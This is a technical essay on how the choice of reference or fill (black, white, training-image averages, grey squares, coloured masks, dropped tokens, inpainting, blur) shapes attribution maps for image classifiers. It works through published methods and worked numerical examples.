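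They derived this from the formula and did not show a map with a black reference. The derivation is sound for pixels close to black. A brown lesion would keep part of its credit, but the paler skin around it is further from black and could receive more. A doctor might then conclude that the network had not used the lesion. Margeloiu and colleagues' networks also took inputs rescaled with the ImageNet means and standard deviations, so an array of zeros would have been grey, and the objection to black would not have applied to it.

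### Exchanging black for white

If black hides dark regions, white should hide bright ones. Zhang and colleagues compared black, white and random references for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on VGG19, another ImageNet network. For a white dog on a black background, maps with a white reference emphasised the background more than the dog. For green apples on a white background, maps with a black reference emphasised the white surroundings.

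These are a few example pictures without measurements, from a paper that promotes a rival method, but they agree with the formula. A pixel of raw brightness $v$ lies at a distance $v$ from black and $1 - v$ from white, so the farther it is from one reference, the closer it is to the other, as in the two-pixel example of the previous section.

The rival method, A-FMI, produced more consistent maps when the reference changed. It compares the image and the reference in the network's last convolutional layer, where the values represent patterns the network has detected, so it doesn't directly measure differences in pixel colour. A black and a white rectangle may trigger a similar weak response in that layer, which would explain the consistency. However, a consistent map can still be wrong, and the layer's coarse resolution limits how precisely the map can locate anything.

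Averaging the black and white maps does not remove the blind spot. If the gradient is constant, the average distance is

$$\frac{(v - 0) + (v - 1)}{2} = v - 0.5$$

which is the distance from a mid-grey reference. Pixels of medium brightness now get no credit. Viewing the two maps side by side avoids this, because a pixel near one of the references is far from the other.

### Averaging over training images

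The main reply to the problem of black is expected gradients, the method with which Erion and colleagues average over references from the training data. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

$D$ is the collection of training images, and $U(0,1)$ means that every position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. To estimate the average, a computer repeats these steps $k$ times:

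1. Draw a training image $x'$ at random.
2. Draw a random position $\alpha$ and blend the two images accordingly.
3. Calculate the gradient at the blend and multiply it by $x_i - x'_i$.

The map is the mean of the $k$ results. Running integrated gradients separately for 100 references, with 50 steps each, would take 5,000 gradients. Expected gradients needs far less computation because it takes only one gradient for each reference it draws.

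Expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients with one reference, because both the reference and the position vary at random. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples and found that the credits approached their correct total more slowly than those of integrated gradients with the same number. Erion and colleagues used 100 for their maps of digits and small colour photographs. They also show that one sample is enough when the maps are used in training a network, because the errors average out over many training steps, which doesn't happen when mapping a single photograph.

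Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data. It scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of them, mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The data were not photographs, so the results provide little evidence about dark regions in pictures. The altered MNIST digits are better evidence, because the black corner of a 0 differs from the corners of nearly all other digits, and the method's maps in the article highlight that corner.

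The method has a blind spot of its own, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier. If the gradient for input $i$ has the constant value $w_i$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of that input over the training images. This is the map that integrated gradients would give with the average training image as its only reference. An input with its usual value gets no credit, however large its weight.

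The MNIST corners also illustrate this. If all ten digits are equally common, the average corner brightness is 127.5. The corner of a 0 is 127.5 below the average, and that of a 4 is only about 14 below it. If a linear classifier gave the corner the same weight for both digits, the corner would get nine times as much credit for the 0 as for the 4. Deep networks are not linear, and positive and negative differences need not cancel as neatly. But the map still leaves out the mean output over the references, including whatever the network responds to in a typical training image.

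This matters for specialised collections. Margeloiu and colleagues trained on 2,400 pictures, 800 for each type of lesion, each cropped to its centre. Nearly all references from such a set would have a lesion in the middle. Expected gradients would then explain how one lesion differs from others and give little credit to the darkness they all share. Using photographs of healthy skin as references would restore that credit.

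Even with a realistic reference, some images in the calculation are unrealistic. Halfway along the path, the network receives a blend of two unrelated photographs, unlike anything in its training data.

### References from the opposite class

Some researchers choose references by class. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain classifiers of pathology slides, which are tissue scans so large that the software cuts them into patches. To explain why a classifier labels a slide as tumour, they sample reference patches from slides without a tumour.

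The usual baselines can be misleading when a slide classifier receives features instead of pixels. Another network first turns each patch of the slide into a list of features. A list of zeros does not correspond to a colour, and it may have an unintended meaning or lie far from any real patch. The mean of the data set favours the most common class. Random patches from the whole data set may come from the same class as the slide, and comparing the slide with them then removes the evidence that the comparison should reveal.

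Vu and colleagues say that opposite-class references give clearer maps, including with ordinary integrated gradients. Their experiments do not isolate this effect, because every method with a reference used the same opposite-class patches. With one classifier on lymph node slides, their own method scored 0.950 and integrated gradients scored 0.891. That difference reflects the methods and does not show how black, average or random references would have done.

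An opposite-class reference shows only why the classifier predicted tumour rather than healthy tissue. Features common to both kinds of slide get little credit, even if the classifier could not work without them. With two classes, the comparison is clear, but ImageNet has 1,000, and a killer whale has no natural opposite among them. The water around the whale would lose most of its credit if the reference were photographs of other sea animals, but would keep it if the reference were photographs of furniture.

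## Grey and other uniform fills: colour and texture removed together

Zeiler and Fergus used their sliding grey square to test whether their network located the object or merely used its surroundings, and they concluded that it located the object. In one photograph, the output depended most on a car's wheel, although the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer was the text on the car. A grey square works reasonably well for showing which places matter, but is less useful for identifying cues because it replaces the colour, texture and any outline in the covered area together.

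### What a grey square removes and adds

Suppose the square is 32 pixels wide and covers part of a ginger cat. It changes the picture in four ways:

1. Every covered pixel takes the same grey, so the ginger disappears.
2. The variation between neighbouring pixels falls to zero. This removes the stripes and hairs, along with any outline that ran through the area.
3. A sharp border appears along the four sides, about 128 pixels in total. Its strength depends on the surroundings. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a square of brightness 0.5 makes a step of 0.45 on black fur at 0.05, but a step of only 0.05 on pavement at 0.45.
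4. The covered area becomes a perfectly smooth grey patch, which may itself count as evidence for classes with smooth grey surfaces.

Occlusion measures only the combined effect. If the contributions simply add up, the score of the covered area is

$$f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x)) = R - A$$

where $R$ is what the removed colour, texture and outline contributed to the class score, and $A$ is what the added border and smooth patch contribute. Suppose $R$ is 0.3 and $A$ is −0.2, because the border and the patch count against "cat". The area then gets a score of 0.5, and two fifths of it comes from the fill. If $A$ were 0.3, the area would score zero despite everything the square had removed.

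In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested what fills contribute by giving a network images that contained only a fill. A neutral fill should produce almost equal scores for all classes. With most of the fills they tried, the network confidently predicted some class. A small patch inside a photograph probably has a weaker effect than a whole image of the same fill, but there is no reason to assume it has none.

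*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an extension of the 2014 grey square that uses random pixel values instead. This avoids the smooth patch, but the random pixels form a fine-grained texture of their own, and the border remains.

### Cues that survive under the square

A grey square can change every pixel it covers and still leave a cue in place, most simply when the object is itself close to grey. For example, a mid-grey square on an elephant removes the wrinkles but hardly changes the colour. If the classifier relies on both, its output falls only because the wrinkles are gone, so the colour seems unused. Setting pixels to zero after ImageNet normalisation also turns them grey and can have the same effect.

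Repeated texture survives for a different reason, which is that the square hides only a small part of it. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square covers one forty-ninth of the area. If a leopard takes up a quarter of the picture, a square placed on it hides about 8% of its spotted coat. A classifier that averages its response to spots over the coat loses about 8% of that response, but one that uses only the strongest response may lose nothing. Every position of the square would then give a score near zero, even though the classifier could depend entirely on the spots. A larger square would hide more spots, but it would also hide more of the leopard's outline and make the map coarser.

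In the third case, the classifier uses smoothness itself, for example by recognising an airliner partly from the even sky around it. Suppose each patch of background contributes 1 minus its local variation. A patch of sky with a variation of 0.05 contributes 0.95, and a uniform fill contributes 1. Covering the patch with the fill therefore raises the output by 0.05, and the patch appears in the map as slight evidence against "airliner". A fill of random pixels would lower the output by destroying the smoothness.

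### Masking with five colours

One way to learn more about colour is to repeat the masking with several fills. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, did this with MC-RISE, an extension of RISE that paints the hidden regions in different colours and produces a separate map for each colour. MC-RISE builds its masks from a coarse random grid, as RISE does. It masks each cell with probability $p_{\text{mask}}$ and gives each masked cell one of $K$ colours, each equally likely. After the smooth enlargement of the grid, each pixel $\lambda$ has a weight $m_k(\lambda)$ for each colour $k$ and a weight $m_0(\lambda)$ for the original picture, and these weights add up to 1. The classifier receives a blend of the picture and the colours:

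$$\tilde{x}(\lambda) = m_0(\lambda)\,x(\lambda) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k(\lambda)\,c_k$$

Here $c_k$ stands for the red, green and blue values of colour $k$. The score of a pixel for that colour is

$$S(\lambda, k) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}) \mid m_k(\lambda) = 1\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}) \mid m_0(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

A pixel's score for colour $k$ is the average output when that colour covers the pixel, minus the average output when the pixel is visible. A negative score means that painting the pixel in that colour lowers the output.

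Subtracting the second average also brings the scores of pixels without influence close to zero in MC-RISE. In RISE, such pixels do not score zero. Hatakeyama and colleagues found that RISE scores ran from 0.016 to 0.023 for one picture and from 0.375 to 0.550 for another, so no single threshold could separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones.

They used 8,000 masks, a masking probability of 0.5 and five colours: pure red, green, blue, white and black. Ignoring the blending where cells meet, each pixel is visible in about 4,000 of the masked pictures and replaced by each colour in about 800. With more colours, there would be fewer masks for each.

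Hatakeyama and colleagues give these rules for reading the five maps at a given pixel:

- **Negative for every colour:** the original texture supports the class, and the overall colour is not relevant.
- **Positive for every colour:** the original texture counts against the class.
- **Near zero for every colour:** the pixel is irrelevant.
- **Negative for some colour:** the pixel's original colour supports the class, and the new colour weakens the evidence.
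- **Positive for some colour:** that colour would support the class, but the image lacks it there.
- **Near zero for some colour:** to the classifier, that colour is similar to the original one.

They applied the rules to German traffic signs. On one sign with a white arrow, painting the arrow lowered the output whichever colour they used, so they concluded that its shape mattered. Around the arrow, blue and green had positive scores, and they concluded that the blue-like colour of that area mattered. Neither LIME nor RISE could reveal such a difference. (LIME switches parts of an image on and off at random, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the parts that were on. The weight of each part is its score.)

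The rules refer to "texture", but a uniform fill removes an arrow's outline as well as any texture within it. Even a correct reading therefore separates colour from texture and shape combined, not from texture alone.

### The deletion scores and the fill behind them

Hatakeyama and colleagues compared the methods with a version of the deletion test. The score is the area under the curve of the classifier's output, so a lower score means the output falls sooner.

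| Images and network | LIME | RISE | MC-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 0.1324 | 0.0664 | 0.0270 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 0.1294 | 0.0627 | 0.0204 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1146 | 0.1046 | 0.0980 |

On traffic signs, MC-RISE scores 59% lower than RISE with one network and 67% lower with the other. On ImageNet, it scores only 6% lower. Hatakeyama and colleagues attribute this difference to colour being more important in traffic signs.

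The test may favour MC-RISE, however, because it fills each removed pixel with the colour that MC-RISE found most damaging there. LIME and RISE do not provide colours, and the paper does not state which fill their pixels received. The RISE maps were made with black. If the test also used black for RISE, MC-RISE had two advantages, a different pixel order and a more damaging fill. The fill alone could account for much of the gap on traffic signs, where the right colour can make one sign resemble another. Removing pixels in RISE's order and filling them with MC-RISE's colours would separate the two effects.

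### Does the same sign for every colour point to texture?

The most important of the reading rules can fail even for a very simple classifier. Suppose the output depends only on how close each pixel is to mid-grey:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\lambda} \left\lVert x(\lambda) - g \right\rVert, \qquad g = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

$N$ is the number of pixels, and the double bars denote the distance between two colours. This classifier uses only colour, since shuffling the pixels would not change its output. Red, green, blue, white and black are all the same distance from mid-grey, $\sqrt{3 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$. On a picture of an evenly grey object, all five fills therefore lower the output by the same amount. Under the rules, this wrongly implies that texture matters and colour does not.

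Adding grey would help because its score would be zero, whereas yellow, magenta and cyan are just as far from mid-grey as the existing fills. More generally, it makes sense to include the tested region's average colour among the fills. If that fill lowers the output as much as the others do, the loss of colour cannot explain the drop.

A drop under every colour can also come from the fills being unnatural. In the earlier formula, $A$ may be negative for all five colours, which would make all five scores negative even if the classifier used no texture. About half of each masked picture is covered in coloured blotches, so it is out of distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier was trained on. On ImageNet, most of the five-colour maps differed little from colour to colour, and Hatakeyama and colleagues inferred that the network depended more on detailed texture than on colour. The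 same pattern would appear if painting any colour over an object lowered the classifier's output because the result looked unnatural. In their example maps with a black fill and the corrected zero, the background scored close to zero, which is some evidence against a penalty for every painted area. There could still be a penalty only where the paint crosses the object.

Different fill colours can also give different results because they change which edges are visible. A white fill over the blue around a white arrow removes the arrow's edge, but a red fill leaves it visible. A classifier that recognised the arrow only by its outline would therefore respond differently to the two fills.

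The choice of colours also affects which explanations researchers can find. One network mistook a "Priority road" sign for "No vehicles". Painting the centre red strongly raised the score for "Priority road", and Hatakeyama and colleagues suggested that the error came from a lack of red there, possibly because of overexposure. But the centre of the German priority sign is yellow, which was not in the set of colours, so red was probably the closest substitute. When they used eight colours on another sign, red, yellow and magenta in the centre all raised the confidence.

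Hachiya and Nisawa (2024), in *Randomized Channel-pass Mask for Channel-wise Explanation of Black-box Models*, criticise MC-RISE because someone has to choose suitable colours by hand. Their masks keep or exclude each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, so the scores refer to the colour values in the picture itself. But an excluded value still needs a number in its place, so the method still needs a reference. MC-RISE remains in use, and xaitk-saliency's *MC-RISE Tutorial* presents it as part of an open toolkit.

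### What filled patches do to predictions

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the fills themselves distort a classifier's predictions. They use "missingness bias" for distortions caused by the method of removing part of an image. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out more and more of the patches, and tested the results on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

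The network misclassified one photograph of a flatworm whether the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection were blacked out, answering "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Across the whole set, blacking out half of each image at random shifted the predictions towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

These answers are less surprising given how many edges the blacked-out patches create. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Blacking out half of them at random creates about 180 borders between a black patch and a visible one. Together, these borders add nearly 3,000 pixels of straight horizontal and vertical edges, arranged on a grid.

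The predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least important patches first, so the loss of important content cannot be the main cause. They then used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, to check whether the new predictions were related to the old ones. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture.

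Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with grey (the average colour of the data set), with one random colour per image and with a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. The problem persisted with other patch sizes, irregular patches and other convolutional networks. Very large patches reduced it, possibly because they add fewer borders for the same covered area.

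They also made LIME maps with the eight fill colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1. These include all five MC-RISE colours. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared which patches the two maps ranked highest. With ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random rankings would. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since LIME had only 1,000 masks for 196 patches. Even so, getting different maps from different fills may not be evidence that the classifier uses colour. MC-RISE may be less affected because it uses more masks and blends them more softly.

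### Dropping patches instead of filling them

A convolutional network needs a complete image because its filters slide over every position, but a vision transformer does not. It cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. The later layers combine information across tokens and can process any number of them. Jain and colleagues removed part of an image without using a fill colour by deleting that part's tokens before these layers and leaving the positions of the others unchanged.

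The transformer kept its original predictions much longer than ResNet-50, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Jain and colleagues also removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still identified the other objects. The transformer did so more consistently with dropped tokens than ResNet-50 did with black areas.

Part of the benefit comes from using a transformer, which showed far less bias than ResNet-50 even when patches were blacked out. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Covered areas also disturbed ResNet-50's predictions much less after Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half of the patches blacked out. But retraining produces a different network, and a map of the new network may not explain the old one. Retraining the transformer with dropped tokens made little difference, so one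 can drop tokens in the original network without retraining it.

Dropping tokens makes LIME maps perfectly consistent across fill colours only because there is no fill, so that consistency does not show that the maps are correct. Dropping a token also removes the colour, the texture and the piece of outline in its patch together, so the map still doesn't show which of them mattered. A network could in principle also infer the outline of the gap, since the remaining tokens carry their positions. Repeated texture also remains a problem, because a leopard with one missing patch still has spots in all the others.

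### Correcting the outputs

Filling patches instead of dropping them can still change a vision transformer's prediction misleadingly. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Black patches over irrelevant parts of the scan change its answer to "healthy", although the tumour remains visible. An occlusion map would then mark those parts as important to the diagnosis.

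They leave the network unchanged and correct its raw class scores $z$ with a linear formula:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Training uses pairs of complete and partly blacked-out images to adjust the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$, so that the class given by the corrected scores for the blacked-out image matches, as often as possible, the class that the network predicted for the complete one. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. Separate corrections for different proportions of covered area worked better than a single one, because the bias varies with the amount covered.

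Sridhar and colleagues tested their correction by comparing how often the network predicted each class with and without black patches. The correction often, but not always, did better than filling with the average colour, retraining or making the transformer ignore the covered patches. LIME and SHAP maps of the brain scans also improved on a standard test. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial fault of the outputs.

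That conclusion may be too strong. The measure depends only on overall class frequencies, so a network could score perfectly while misclassifying individual images. The training target has a similar weakness, because it remains the original class even when the random patches cover the tumour. The correction therefore also compensates for real losses of evidence, which a map is supposed to show.

### Fills that look real

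Another remedy is to fill the covered area using an inpainting model, a generative network that produces plausible content based on the surroundings. *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023) uses one to remove objects from photographs, because a constant fill would make the pictures too different from the training data. A good inpainting leaves no visible border or conspicuous smooth patch.

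The result of inpainting depends on which part of the picture is missing. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) looked for the smallest area whose replacement would lower the class probability most. For a picture of a bird, this meant removing the bird, and the inpainting model filled the gap with realistic background. An earlier method, FIDO-CA, also kept the object and used the same model to replace the background. The model had not learned to do that, and it put feathers and beaks in the surroundings. Maps made this way consistently did worse in Agarwal and Nguyen's evaluation. The size of the gap matters too, because an inpainting model has little context to work from when most of the picture is missing.

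An inpainting model can make obvious errors, such as adding feathers to the background, but even a flawless fill can restore the content that someone wanted to remove. In an example from *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, the model completely removed the people from a picture but restored the missing part of a horse. That fill would not have worked for testing whether a classifier needed the horse.

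Picard and colleagues measured how much each fill lowered the network's class scores and how far it moved the image from familiar ones, judged by the network's internal features. Fills that removed more information generally produced stranger images, and inpainting did not solve the problem. They propose computing, for each network, a fill image that brings the features in the second-to-last layer close to zero. This improved this trade-off, but the fill still replaces colour, texture and outline together.

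### The husky and the snow

Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow around them. It gives "husky" a score of 0.9 when there is snow and 0.2 when there is none, whatever animal is in the picture. We then remove the snow and fill the gap with an inpainting model. Because that model has learned that huskies usually stand in snow, it fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's score stays at 0.9, so the relevance map assigns no importance to the snow.

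Sarpong and Commey provide the terms for this problem. Let $S$ be the visible parts of the image and $\bar{S}$ the covered parts. With a fixed reference, the value of the visible parts is

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S,\ x'_{\bar{S}})$$

A perfect inpainting model, averaged over many fills, would give the conditional value instead:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

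This is the classifier's average output over all real images $X$ that match the visible parts. When the parts of an image depend on each other, as dogs and snow do here, the two definitions generally give different maps.

If 95% of husky pictures contain snow, the conditional value with only the dog visible is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.865$, so covering the snow lowers the output by 0.035. Filling with grass would lower it by 0.7. Covering the dog changes nothing, because the classifier ignores it. A map made with realistic fills would therefore be almost blank, despite the output of 0.9.

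Methods that compare many combinations of visible parts can also assign credit to irrelevant parts. If 30% of all pictures contain snow, the average output with nothing visible is 0.41. Revealing the dog first raises it to 0.865, because a husky makes snow likely. Revealing the snow first raises it to 0.9, and the dog then adds nothing. Shapley values average the two orders, which gives the dog 0.23 and the snow 0.26, even though the classifier does not use the dog.

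The 0.035 correctly describes how little the snow adds for someone who already knows that the picture contains a husky, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the classifier will do with a husky on a lawn, where its output falls to 0.2.

Removing the dog instead can expose the reliance on snow, because an output that stays at 0.9 must come from the background. *Corner Cases* (2025) used inpainting to remove objects from ImageNet photographs, with slightly enlarged masks so that no edges remained. The backgrounds still helped a network predict the label. A separate object detector suggested that few backgrounds contained overlooked objects, so most of the remaining evidence probably came from the scenery.

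To measure the effect of the snow itself, a researcher has to replace it with something realistic that isn't snow, such as grass. The researcher must already suspect the snow to try this, and an almost blank map gives no reason to suspect it.

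## Blurred copies: fine detail removed, colour left in place

Blurring fills a region without requiring a generative model, a choice of colour or a guess about what the classifier relies on. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so the fill comes from the photograph itself. Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur to the other fills they tried, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adopted their idea as a reference image for integrated gradients. The article presents blur as attractive because an out-of-focus picture matches people's intuition of missing information. However, blurring removes fine detail and leaves colour in place, so a blurred tomato is still red.

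### Constant colour, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi gave every pixel a mask value $m$ between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete) and compared three ways of deleting. A pixel could fade towards an average colour, fade towards random noise, or take a blurred value, with a blur width of up to 10 pixels. Instead of sliding a square over the picture, they had a computer search for the smallest deletion that lowers the class score:

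$$\min_m \;\; \lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x; m)$ is the picture after deletion, $u$ runs over the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for deleting more of them.

A search like this can find masks that confuse the network without removing the object. In one photograph, a mask with a constant fill put sharp, unnatural shapes into the sky and did not cover the pole. Fong and Vedaldi argue that constant fills and noise create these artefacts more easily than blur, because they can produce sharp colour contrasts. A grey square leaves a sharp border on black fur, whereas blurred fur stays about as dark as its surroundings. But blur also makes the region smoother, which could affect a classifier that responds to smoothness.

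Their evidence that blur works better is modest. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the named object, ordinary occlusion succeeded on 44.5% of about 20,000 images, and occlusion with blurred, soft-edged circles on 45.4%. The patches also differed in shape and softness, so blur may not explain the gain.

Fong and Vedaldi also simplified masks they had found with blur and applied them to 5,000 photographs with all three fills. The class scores fell quickly with each fill. This shows that the masks covered regions that mattered, but it cannot reveal regions missed in the search with blur. If a classifier used only the colour of a large wall, blurring the wall would barely change the output, so nothing would lead the search to include it.

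Their measure of the fall in score also leaves out colour, because its scale runs from the score of the original photograph to the score of the fully blurred one. Suppose a network gives a photograph 0.9 and its blurred copy 0.3, because the colours alone produce a score of 0.3. A mask that lowers the score to 0.3 then counts as complete suppression.

Blur may have influenced a finding about animals. In 3,558 pictures from 76 animal classes, masks made with blur marked eyes as more important than feet in every class. The difference was large for tigers and very small for bison. The networks may rely on faces, but blur could also explain the result because it completely removes small, contrasting details such as eyes. A bison's dark eye in dark fur has less contrast to lose than a tiger's. Repeating the mask search with a constant fill would help separate the two explanations.

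### What remains after subtracting the blurred copy

With a blurred reference, the distance in the integrated gradients formula is the photograph minus its blurred copy. A pixel that resembles its neighbours is close to their average, so it gets little credit. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" describes this drawback as a bias towards high-frequency information, or fine detail.

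The size of the effect depends on the width of the blur. A Gaussian blur weights a neighbour at distance $r$ by

$$g_\sigma(r) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-r^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width in pixels. About 39% of the total weight lies within a distance of $\sigma$, and 99% lies within $3\sigma$.

Take a pattern of smooth stripes that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels. Blurring leaves the stripes in place but multiplies their contrast by

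$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

At $\sigma = 10$, stripes with a wavelength of 20 pixels keep 0.7% of their contrast in the blurred copy, so the other 99.3% can receive credit. Stripes with a wavelength of 100 pixels keep 82%, which leaves only 18% for the difference between photograph and reference. Blurring halves the contrast at a wavelength of about $5.3\,\sigma$.

Flat areas of colour disappear from the difference even more completely. Consider an evenly coloured disc of radius $R$ on an even background. At the centre, the blurred value is an average in which the disc has a weight of $1 - e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}$ and the background has the rest. The centre therefore differs from its blurred copy by

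$$e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}$$

times the contrast between disc and background. For a disc of radius 30, about a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel image, this is 1% at $\sigma = 10$ and 32% at $\sigma = 20$.

| Pattern | Contrast left in the difference, σ = 10 | Contrast left in the difference, σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, wavelength 20 | 99% | 100% |
| Stripes, wavelength 50 | 55% | 96% |
| Stripes, wavelength 100 | 18% | 55% |
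| Stripes, wavelength 200 | 5% | 18% |
| Centre of a disc, radius 15 | 32% | 75% |
| Centre of a disc, radius 30 | 1% | 32% |
| Centre of a disc, radius 60 | 0% | 1% |

The width $\sigma$ determines how large a coloured region must be to vanish from the map. A red berry can keep much of its credit at a width that removes nearly all of it from the middle of a red car. Enlarging the photograph before blurring it also changes the effect of a given $\sigma$, so a published map should include both the blur width and the image size.

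### A colour classifier whose map shows an outline

Near the edge of the disc, the blurred copy mixes the two colours about equally. Pixels just inside and just outside the edge therefore differ from it by roughly half the contrast, in opposite directions.

A blurred reference can make a classifier that relies on colour appear to rely on shape. Suppose a classifier outputs the average redness of a picture, and the picture is a red disc of radius 30 on grey. The classifier cannot use shape, since rearranging the pixels would not change its output. With a blurred reference at $\sigma = 10$, the centre of the disc gets almost no credit. A ring of positive credit appears just inside the edge, and a ring of negative credit just outside it. If the software displays absolute values, the two rings merge into a bright outline, and a reader could easily conclude that the classifier recognises round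 things.

The credits add up to zero because blurring spreads the redness out without changing its average. As in the two-pixel example, where colour got no credit against the blurred copy, the missing amount is in $f(x')$, the output for the blurred reference. Comparing $f(x)$ with $f(x')$ would reveal the problem, since the two are equal.

### Choosing the width

Brocki and Chung (2022) describe the trade-off in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*. A slight blur adds almost no artefacts but hardly removes any information. A wider blur removes more but is more likely to add artefacts, and a very wide one leaves something close to a single colour. They blurred whole ImageNet photographs at different widths and chose $\sigma = 14$ because they required ResNet-50's accuracy to drop to zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*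 used $\sigma = 20$ in its tests and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

A network can score zero accuracy on blurred photographs that still contain some of the cues it uses. If it needs both the colour and the pitted peel to recognise an orange, it will fail on a blurred orange that has kept its colour. The class score of the reference can then be near zero while colour still gets no credit, as with the reference (1, 0) in Sarpong and Commey's product example. At $\sigma = 14$, the centre of a disc of radius 30 keeps 10% of its contrast in the difference between the original and its blurred copy, and at a radius of 42 it keeps 1%.

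Widening the blur eventually brings the colour of large regions back into the map. To keep 90% of the contrast at the centre of a disc, $\sigma$ must be more than twice the radius, or about 65 pixels for a radius of 30. At such widths, the blurred copy of a 224-pixel photograph has little structure left. Wang and colleagues note that ever stronger blurring approaches the mean value of the whole picture. An extremely blurred reference is therefore a uniform reference in the photograph's average colour.

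That average still contains colour information. If an orange fills 60% of a picture, the average colour is 60% orange and 40% background. The fruit then differs from the reference by only 40% of its contrast with the background, while the background differs by 60%. For an underwater photograph in which everything is blue, even the most extreme blur gives a blue reference. (Software also has to assume some colour beyond the picture's frame. If it assumes black, a wide blur darkens the picture from the edges inwards, and the limit is black instead of the average colour.)

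### Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) use blur differently in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. Ordinary integrated gradients with a blurred reference follows a straight path, so the picture halfway is an even blend of the blurred copy and the sharp photograph. It looks like a faint sharp picture on top of a blurred one, and even the thinnest hairs have half their contrast. In Blur Integrated Gradients, the path instead consists of copies with less and less blur. Large shapes appear first, and the hairs come in only at the very end. The credit of the pixel at position $u$ is

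$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(u) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_\alpha(u)}\,\frac{\partial L_\alpha(u)}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

where $L_\alpha$ is the photograph blurred with $\alpha = 2\sigma^2$. The first factor is the gradient for the blurred picture, and the second is the rate at which the pixel changes as the blur changes. In practice, a computer starts from a large finite blur and adds up small steps.

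Xu and colleagues chose this path because it should only destroy structure on the way from the photograph to the reference. As the blur increases, bright spots never get brighter and dark spots never get darker. A straight path to random noise lacks this property because the noise adds its own spots. In their starfish example, the map made with that path highlights places away from the animal. Under a few further conditions, such as treating all directions alike, the Gaussian is the only blur that never strengthens a spot.

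They also checked the network's last wrong answer before it reached the right class. For lemons, the most frequent one was "ping-pong ball" on the blur path and "jackfruit" on the path from noise. Across 100 classes, the wrong answers on the blur path were closer to the right class in WordNet, with an average distance of 8.59 compared with 9.17 on the noise path. This modestly supports the view that blurred pictures confuse a network less than noisy ones.

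The method has a reference, which Sarpong and Commey identify as the heavily blurred input, although Xu and colleagues say the method removes the need to choose one. The user has to decide how heavy the blur should be. *IG2* (2024) objects that such a reference depends entirely on the picture being explained, so it contains no information about what other classes look like.

Sarpong and Commey also point out that the credit at each position now belongs to the blurred value there, not to the original pixel. Completeness still holds, but each credit refers to a mix of many neighbouring pixels.

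### The scale of a cue

The blur path can show how fine a detail the network relies on. Xu and colleagues found that most of the credit for "Maltese dog" came between $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 0$, while most of the credit for "steel arch bridge" came between $\sigma = 6$ and $\sigma = 3$. Both objects fill about the same part of their pictures in ImageNet, so size alone does not explain the difference. A blur of $\sigma = 3$ halves the contrast of stripes with a wavelength of about 16 pixels, and $\sigma = 6$ does the same at about 32 pixels. The network therefore needed finer detail for the dog, which makes sense if it has to tell one breed from another.

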